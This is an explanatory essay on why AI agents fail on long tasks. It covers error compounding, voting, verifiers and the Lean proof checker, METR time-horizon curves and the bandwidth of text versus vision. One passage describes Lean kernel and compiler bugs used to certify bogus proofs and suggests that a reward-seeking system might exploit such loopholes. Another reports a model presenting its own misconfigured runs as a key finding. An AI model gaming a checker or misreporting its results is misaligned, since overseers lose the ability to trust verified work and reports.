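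An average error rate can hide such moves, as Checkers Jumping showed. If a model's errors are spread evenly at one per thousand moves, we would expect the first two votes to both be wrong on about one move in the whole run. But a model that is wrong half the time on 0.2% of the moves and never wrong elsewhere would have the same average. The first two votes would then both be wrong on about 500 moves, and voting on those roughly 2,000 moves would be no better than tossing a coin. Researchers call errors that cluster like this correlated, and voting does not reliably correct them.

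MAKER's errors were partly correlated. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors had been spread evenly, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The model was wrong about 10% of the time when its answer ran past 700 tokens, which suggests it had become confused. The program threw away long or badly formatted answers, which removed some of these double errors. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that an odd reaction to one wording doesn't affect them all, though this wouldn't help with a mistake the model makes under every wording.

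### Verifiers and retries

A verifier tests each candidate by some rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the verifier rejects a candidate, the system goes back to the last accepted result and tries again. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* works out how reliable this is. Let ρ be the chance that the verifier rejects an attempt, α the share of accepted results that are wrong, and R the number of attempts allowed per step. The chance of completing N steps with every accepted result correct is then at least

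[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

The table shows this minimum for 100 steps when the verifier rejects half of all attempts.

| Accepted results that are wrong (α) | 6 attempts per step | 12 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 20% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 88% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 37% |

More attempts make the system less likely to get stuck, but they do nothing about the errors the verifier lets through. With unlimited attempts, the formula becomes LeCun's, with α in place of e.

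The value of α depends on the model as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of the model's candidates are right, about 0.6% of the accepted results are wrong. If only 10% are right, 32% of the accepted results are wrong, because the verifier has to check many more wrong candidates. A mediocre verifier therefore can't make up for a weak model, however many times the model retries.

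The formula is a worst case because it assumes that the system ignores why its last attempt was rejected and never repairs a result it has accepted. Coding agents read error messages before trying again and revise earlier files.

The paper's experiments show why it helps to keep finished work, though they don't test the formula. Eight models had to solve two unrelated mathematics problems in a single run, and on average they solved both in 8.2% of first runs. With 32 to 128 runs per pair of problems, at least one run solved both for 33.3% of the pairs. Reaching 33.3% in practice would again require a verifier to pick out the successful run.

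### What a proof checker contributes

In formal mathematics, α is close to zero. A proof in the programming language Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this checking as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless", in contrast to the statistical workings of a language model.

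Lean made the Fermat proof possible at a length where LeCun's formula predicts almost certain failure. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. For an even chance of no fatal error in that many tokens, the per-token error rate e would have to be about one in nine billion. Claude made mistakes far more often than that, but Lean rejected faulty proofs before anything could depend on them. The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

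The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of statements and records which ones depend on which. Each proof only has to show that its statement follows from the statements directly below it, so a failed proof does no damage elsewhere. A false statement does more harm, because agents can waste days trying to prove it. Lean can't prevent this, so other Claude agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews could be wrong. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

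Axiom Math, a start-up, used the same approach on a much longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and ended up with 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) says the staff split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

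The work also exposed human errors. Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, besides many misprints. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Mathematicians had relied on that argument for 40 years, but one of its claims was false. Huxiu reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

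A proof checker can still miss errors because it confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Fermat's theorem is safe from this problem because its statement is short, and Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the statement matched a reference version. The classification is harder to check this way because its statement depends on definitions of whole families of groups.

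The checker can also be faulty. A post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not share this bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda.

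Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a similar trick that left the kernel intact. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results when cutting up a piece of text. This produced a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The bogus proof was marked as checked, but the list of its axioms included an extra one that assumes the compiler's results are correct.

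Researchers found both bugs with the help of AI. A system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find and exploit such a bug by itself, so α could rise if models become good at searching for loopholes. Anthropic took precautions that would catch the Trail of Bits trick and make a kernel bug less dangerous. Its final build fails if the proof uses anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic also had nanoda recheck every part.

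### Whether the model or the harness gets the credit

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from the harness, the software around a model that includes code interpreters and verifiers, and not from scaling up the models. On this view, the model alone is as unreliable as before. He counts the advance as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and expects this approach to work best in coding and mathematics, where formal checks are available.

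The Fermat project gives him some support. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, says "made it possible". The failed attempts had also produced Lean code, some of which ended up in the final proof, so a proof checker alone was evidently not enough. In MAKER, an even clearer case, a small model did well because people had organised the task carefully.

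Defenders of the models can reply that Lean only accepts or rejects proofs. Claude chose which lemmas to try and worked out how to fix broken proofs, generating one token at a time with Lean's error messages in its context. It also reviewed statements for truth, which Lean can't do. Anthropic's staff set occasional priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. Models can also do long calculations without a harness, as GPT-5 did when it added more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn.

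The Fermat agents were following a known proof, much as MAKER followed a known strategy. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the theorem by hand, says that we learn a lot about formalisation from the result but nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, with no existing proof for Claude to follow.

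Asking whether the model or the harness deserves the credit seems only to restate the facts, since neither could have done this work alone. A better test would run old and new models in the same harness and measure how much the results improve. The answer matters less for LeCun's argument, because the Fermat agents ran on a general-purpose language model with ordinary software added around it.

Marcus's point is stronger outside mathematics. No proof kernel can confirm that a legal brief is sound or that a business plan will work, so α in those areas depends on people and on other models, which may make the same mistakes as the first model.

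## How success falls with the length of real tasks

Most work has no proof checker, and its steps are rarely all alike. To see how reliability falls with length in ordinary work, researchers need many different tasks and a common measure of length. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

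### Measuring tasks in human time

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to their results:

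P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, T is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

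The 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found that the horizon had grown faster among models released since 2023, doubling every 131 days. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026.

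That last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

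METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in *MIT Technology Review*.

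### A constant chance of failing per minute

When METR announced the measure in 2025, it remarked that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. This is what LeCun's argument would lead one to expect. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a version of LeCun's formula could describe METR's data. Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by T:

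P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

The 50% horizon is a half-life here, measured in human working time instead of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Success falls exponentially with length when every step in a chain must go right, so Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Comparing the curves by eye, he also found that the exponential fitted about as well as METR's curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He called for a formal test.

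Under this model, solving 2^(−t/T) = 0.8 gives t = 0.322 T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. Ord found an 80%-to-50% ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he judged to be within the margin of error. The gap was wider for two later models, GPT-5 (figures from a post in *tdko's Shortform*; tdo, 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

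| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (prediction) | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

All three ratios are too low. Compared with the prediction, these models fail more often on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon.

People don't fit the constant-hazard curve either. In METR's data, the human success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.4%. Ord mistakenly gives the prediction as 6.25%, which understates how far the human results are from the curve.

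### A hazard that falls

Ord changed his mind within a year. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, credits a reanalysis of METR's data that Gus Hamilton had carried out the month before. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail. It adds one number to the constant-hazard model, the shape k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

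The hazard is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, so it is constant if k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls with time if k is below 1.

Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since an extra adjustable parameter always improves the fit. The value of k was around 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. The table compares success rates for systems with the same 50% horizon. The log-logistic curve in the last column also has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

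| Task length | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 (many models) | k = 0.37 (people) | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% | 97% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% | 84% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 25% | 35% | 41% | 38% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 16% |
| 100 times | effectively 0 | 0.002% | 2% | 3% |

On tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives about one success in a thousand attempts, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives one in 16. The exponential decline that LeCun describes is therefore too steep for these data. But a Weibull curve with k below 1 still approaches zero as tasks get longer, only more slowly.

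Newer models have a lower hazard at every task length, which has driven the growth in horizons, but k has hardly changed. If k measures something like the ability to recover, models now make fewer errors but are no better at recovering from them. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k because its 80% horizon was so short compared with its 50% horizon. Its estimated k was much the same as for other models, which puzzled him, though the data for any single model are noisy.

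The choice of curve also matters, and the data do not settle it. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. Their predictions are similar in the middle of the table, but at a hundred times the horizon they differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. They also differ for very short tasks. In one example from Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

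### Why a falling hazard need not mean recovery

METR's curve compares success rates on tasks of different lengths. It doesn't follow an agent through a single task, so the hazard at hour three is inferred from how much worse agents do on tasks that take people a little over three hours than on tasks that take a little under. A k below 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that agents correct their mistakes, or that they settle into a task once they have understood it.

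That leaves room for another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for a model, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant on every task. The overall success rate is

P(success) = ½ · 2^(−t/100) + ½ · 2^(−t)

which gives 75% at one hour, 47% at ten hours and 44% at twenty. If a single constant hazard applied to all the tasks, going from ten hours to twenty would have cut success from 47% to 22%. It barely falls because the model has already failed nearly all the hard tasks at ten hours, and the remaining successes are on easy ones. The hazard seems to drop even though the model never corrects anything.

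In the extreme case, a model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. The curve then shows the share of tasks at each length that the model can do. It can have any shape, and small errors need not be accumulating.

METR has direct evidence of such clustering. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on one task in 64 and all fail on another one in 64, leaving about 97% of the tasks with mixed results.

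GPT-5's 50% success rate at two hours therefore partly reflects which two-hour tasks it can do. Retrying won't help much with the third of these tasks that it always fails, just as voting doesn't fix a move that a model usually gets wrong. On the third that it always completes, its rate of fatal errors must be low, even though agents take many steps on tasks of this size. LeCun's formula uses a single e for all tasks, but here e seems to vary enormously between them.

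Agents may still correct themselves, and coding agents clearly do fix some bugs, but we cannot infer how often from k. The difference between k = 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people is equally hard to interpret, because the human curve mixes people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. A better test would vary the length of one kind of task, as the running-sum experiments do, or record where each run went irreparably wrong.

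### Tasks without an automatic score

METR's original tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats several differences that METR itself had published. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. The last difference matters for the compounding argument because an agent that can run its code, see it fail and try again can recover from most errors. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong for software, but it is a good reason not to apply the horizons to other jobs. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons. It has also found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

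The November update includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have made some progress at designing evaluations. METR describes newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

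A likely reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. Nobody can quickly confirm that a new research direction was a good choice. If so, the limit comes from the feedback available in training, and a network that did not generate text token by token would have the same limit.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. The models did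 better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

One of the failures shows how an early mistake can spoil a whole project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The error was easy to fix, and rechecking the settings would probably have exposed it.

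In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's scores can't show how reliability changes with task length, because they measure quality rather than the chance of success and cover only a few tasks. The selection of tasks also makes the models look slightly worse over time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

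### What the AI companies see in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates, by task length, how often agents complete research tasks inside the company on their own. The last row below shows the success rate that Ord's constant-hazard model predicts for the longer tasks, which is the square of the rate for the shorter tasks in the first row.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
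|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, if the hazard were constant | 5% | 21% |

Success again falls more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. If typical tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, k is about 0.44 for the October figures, lower than the 0.6 typical of METR's data.

A mixture of simple and hard work could easily produce this. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Doubling the length of a task lowered success by 11 percentage points in October, while the gap between monitoring runs and writing code was 54 points. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision,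 because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that complete 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours may well complete some that take days, but a manager could not count on them to do so.

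In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extrapolate METR's horizons from general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

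OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check of Naam's figure for OpenAI. If the groups are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a Weibull curve through the October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, and a log-logistic curve gives about 16 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore credible. His Google figure comes from a single chart for one period, so it cannot show a trend.

The same curves give a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, up from between 35 and 50 minutes in March. At that rate the horizon doubles every four to five months, close to the pace METR found on its benchmark for models since 2023. The 80% horizon looks far shorter on real work than on the benchmark, but the 50% horizon seems to be growing at a similar rate. Both conclusions rest on only two groups of tasks, so the evidence for them is weak.

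Some of Naam's gap also arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, whereas a company's researchers know their own code. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a task that METR counts as three hours would take 18 minutes inside a company, and the gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four.

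## The argument from the bandwidth of text

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information about the world for a model trained only on text to reach human intelligence. The argument would apply even if the model made no errors, however long the task.

LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, puts the calculation on a single slide. A large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each:

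3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun allows each fibre one byte per second:

5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

He concludes that the child has seen more data than the model. He adds that a person reading 12 hours a day would need 450,000 years to read the model's text, but that figure matches eight hours a day. A person reading 12 hours a day would need about 300,000 years.

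At Harvard in March 2024, LeCun drew a much stronger conclusion from the same comparison, saying the child had seen 50 times more data. The table gives both versions in terabytes (TB, 10¹² bytes).

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 90 TB |
| Rate per nerve fibre | 10 bytes/s | 1 byte/s |
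| Total seen by the child | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Child compared with model | 58 times | 1.3 times |

The ratio fell by a factor of 45 in 18 months, but the conclusion did not change. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a third version, in which the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. At that rate, the child receives 58 TB, less than the 100 TB of text in that version, although both round to 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun still inferred that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". He was making the same comparison in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

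On LeCun's 2025 figures, the child has taken in only 1.3 times as much data as the language model, which is too small a lead to support the claim that training on text will never be enough. A model trained on 39 trillion tokens would take in more data than the child, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models had already reached about 36 trillion that year.

### What the optic nerve carries

LeCun's new figure for the bandwidth of the optic nerve is better than his old one. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the nerve. They repeated each film at least 60 times. Variation between repeats had to be noise, so they subtracted it from the total variation in each cell's signals to get the information about the scene.

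Each ganglion cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on its type. The guinea pig's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells together send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many cells, so it would send about 8.75 million bits per second, similar to an early Ethernet connection. LeCun's figure of one byte, or eight bits, is within the measured range. His earlier figure of ten bytes, or 80 bits, is about six times the top of the range.

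The earlier figure is closer to the nerve's maximum capacity. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a spike, the brief electrical pulse by which neurons signal, carries about two bits. Very strong stimuli can make ganglion cells fire 50 spikes per second, so each fibre can carry at most about 100 bits per second.

The total depends heavily on where along the visual pathway you measure. The estimates below come from Koch and colleagues, Zheng and Meister, and *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity. All assume 16,000 waking hours, and the last column compares each total with LeCun's 90 TB of text.

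| Point of measurement | Rate | Total by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cones, both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 400 MB/s | 23,000 TB | 256 times |
| Optic nerves, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 25 MB/s | 1,440 TB | 16 times |
| Optic nerves, natural scenes (Koch and colleagues, scaled up) | 2.2 MB/s | 126 TB | 1.4 times |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 125 kB/s | 7.2 TB | 1/12 |
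| Reaching the input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 1.25 kB/s | 72 GB | 1/1,250 |
| Human behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 1.25 bytes/s | 72 MB | 1/1,250,000 |

The cortex estimate looks too low. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, so 1.25 kB/s would be the output of only a thousand neurons. Even the optic nerve figures are uncertain. Other experiments collected in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* found rates from about 2 bits per second per cell, in rabbit retinas responding to flashes of light, to 21 in guinea pigs. At those rates, the child would receive between 29 and 302 TB.

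Adding up the information from each cell also counts much of it repeatedly, because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each cell as independent. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* estimated the path of a moving bar from the activity of many ganglion cells. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few cells and then hardly improved, since each extra cell mostly repeated information from the others. A moving bar is much simpler than a natural scene, so this result doesn't give a correction factor for natural vision. LeCun's calculation also counts nearly the same scene twice, because it includes both of a child's eyes.

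### Ten bits per second

The last row of the table gives the rate at which people can be shown to use the information. A fast typist produces ten characters per second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's output about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different activities. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits per second, and a champion at memorising packs of cards took in about 18.

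The estimate counts only differences that change the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts as information, while hitting the same key slightly harder does not. A person acquiring 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 GB. If a child could learn no faster than this, four years of waking life would provide less than a millionth as much information as a model's training text, and LeCun's comparison would fail.

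But a limit on what people do deliberately may not be a limit on what they learn. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects in The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals that keep us standing and walking. Zheng and Meister answer the point about unconscious learning with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens had seen edge orientations spanning 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this perfectly amounts to log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

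This argument seems too quick, because two bits are enough to describe the change only for someone who already knows that orientation is what changed. A learner that has to discover this needs to see far more than two bits of data. The example also concerns the simplest statistics of an image, whereas a four-year-old has learned to recognise hundreds of kinds of objects and to guess how they will behave. The figure of 10 bits per second is good evidence that people use very little of what they see at any one moment, but it doesn't measure how much they needed to see to learn what to ignore.

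### Why bytes are the wrong unit

Raw video is very repetitive. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, while a streaming service uses about 5 million because each frame is so similar to the one before. Sixteen thousand hours of video streamed at that rate would take up 36 TB, less than half of LeCun's figure for the text.

Text can also be compressed, and at one bit per character the 90 TB would shrink to about 11 TB. More importantly, people have already selected what goes into it. Someone who writes that glass breaks when dropped summarises many observations in a few words and leaves out the colour of the floor and the light in the room. Lex Fridman raised this objection with LeCun in 2024, suggesting in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that language may already contain enough wisdom to build a model of the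 physical world. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate representation of our perceptions and mental models, and that we don't use words when we imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees.

In an earlier version of the argument, summarised by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, LeCun grants that video is more redundant than text but says self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, as language models do. LeCun is right, because prediction works only if the parts are related. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, with no pattern left to find.

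Still, redundancy isn't valuable in itself. A system that watches a blank wall for a year can predict every frame, but it has nothing more to learn after the first minute. Television static has more information per second than any film, in Shannon's sense, but there is nothing to learn from it either. A byte count, compressed or not, doesn't distinguish either of these from a child's view of a kitchen.

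LeCun's own theory of learning makes the byte count even less relevant, because he wants models to leave out whatever they can't predict. If a good learner discards most of the detail, the amount of data it receives is a poor measure of how much it learns.

What matters is how much the sensory data improve prediction and action beyond what text already allows. Let Y be something the learner needs to know, T the text and S the sensory data. With H for the remaining uncertainty, the value of the sensory data is

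H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, S)

Suppose that a mug will fit in only one of four cupboards and that the text gives no clue which. A glance at the cupboards removes two bits of uncertainty, so it supplies only two bits of information about where the mug fits, even though megabytes pass through the optic nerves. If the text had already given the measurements, the glance would supply no new information about where the mug fits.

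Nobody can work this out for everything a person needs to know. But researchers can train the same model with and without one kind of sensory data and compare how well the two versions predict and act. This comparison also depends on how much the particular model extracts from the data, whereas the formula assumes an ideal learner.

How much an animal learns from what it sees also depends on its own actions. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein attached pairs of kittens to a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things and received about the same number of bytes. The walking kittens learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out their paws as they approached a surface. The carried kittens did not, at least until they had walked around freely for a while.

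According to LeCun's slides, people upload sixteen thousand hours of video to YouTube in about 30 minutes. This counts against the argument from volume, because if machines simply lacked visual data, developers could have made up the shortage long ago. LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text, which suggests that the obstacle is the training objective.

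### People born blind or deafblind

Someone born without any sight receives nothing useful from the two million optic nerve fibres in LeCun's calculation, and the auditory nerves have only about 30,000 fibres each. Yet people born blind don't have a much poorer understanding of the world than sighted people, as they would if the volume of visual data were decisive.

Blind people even know a good deal about sight. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who at about three used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people blind from early in life how similar various colours were. Their answers formed roughly the same colour wheel as those of sighted people, though later studies found more variation between individuals.

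In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared what people born blind and sighted people know about colour. The blind participants were less likely to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects.

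This is surprising because "bananas are yellow" is easier to pass on in words than a theory of why things have colours. An earlier study by the same group, from 2019, found something similar for animals. Blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about size, shape and skin texture, but disagreed most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to describe. The blind participants seemed to work out what an animal was like from its habitat and what kind of animal it was, rather than remember descriptions.

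This is strong evidence that people can understand something they have never perceived, but it doesn't show that text is enough. The participants could touch a banana, walk across a street and ask a sighted friend a question, so they could connect what they heard about colour to a world they already knew by other means. Text-only models also learn about colour from words, but they have no knowledge from outside text to connect it to.

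Deafblind people come closer to having language alone, though still not very close. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. From the age of six, she learned language through words that her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled into her hand, and she later graduated from Radcliffe College. But she had seen and heard for a year and a half, and she first understood that the spelled words named things when Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. Children born deafblind often acquire only limited language, but many of them have other disabilities as well, so it is hard to know how much of this is due to the missing senses.

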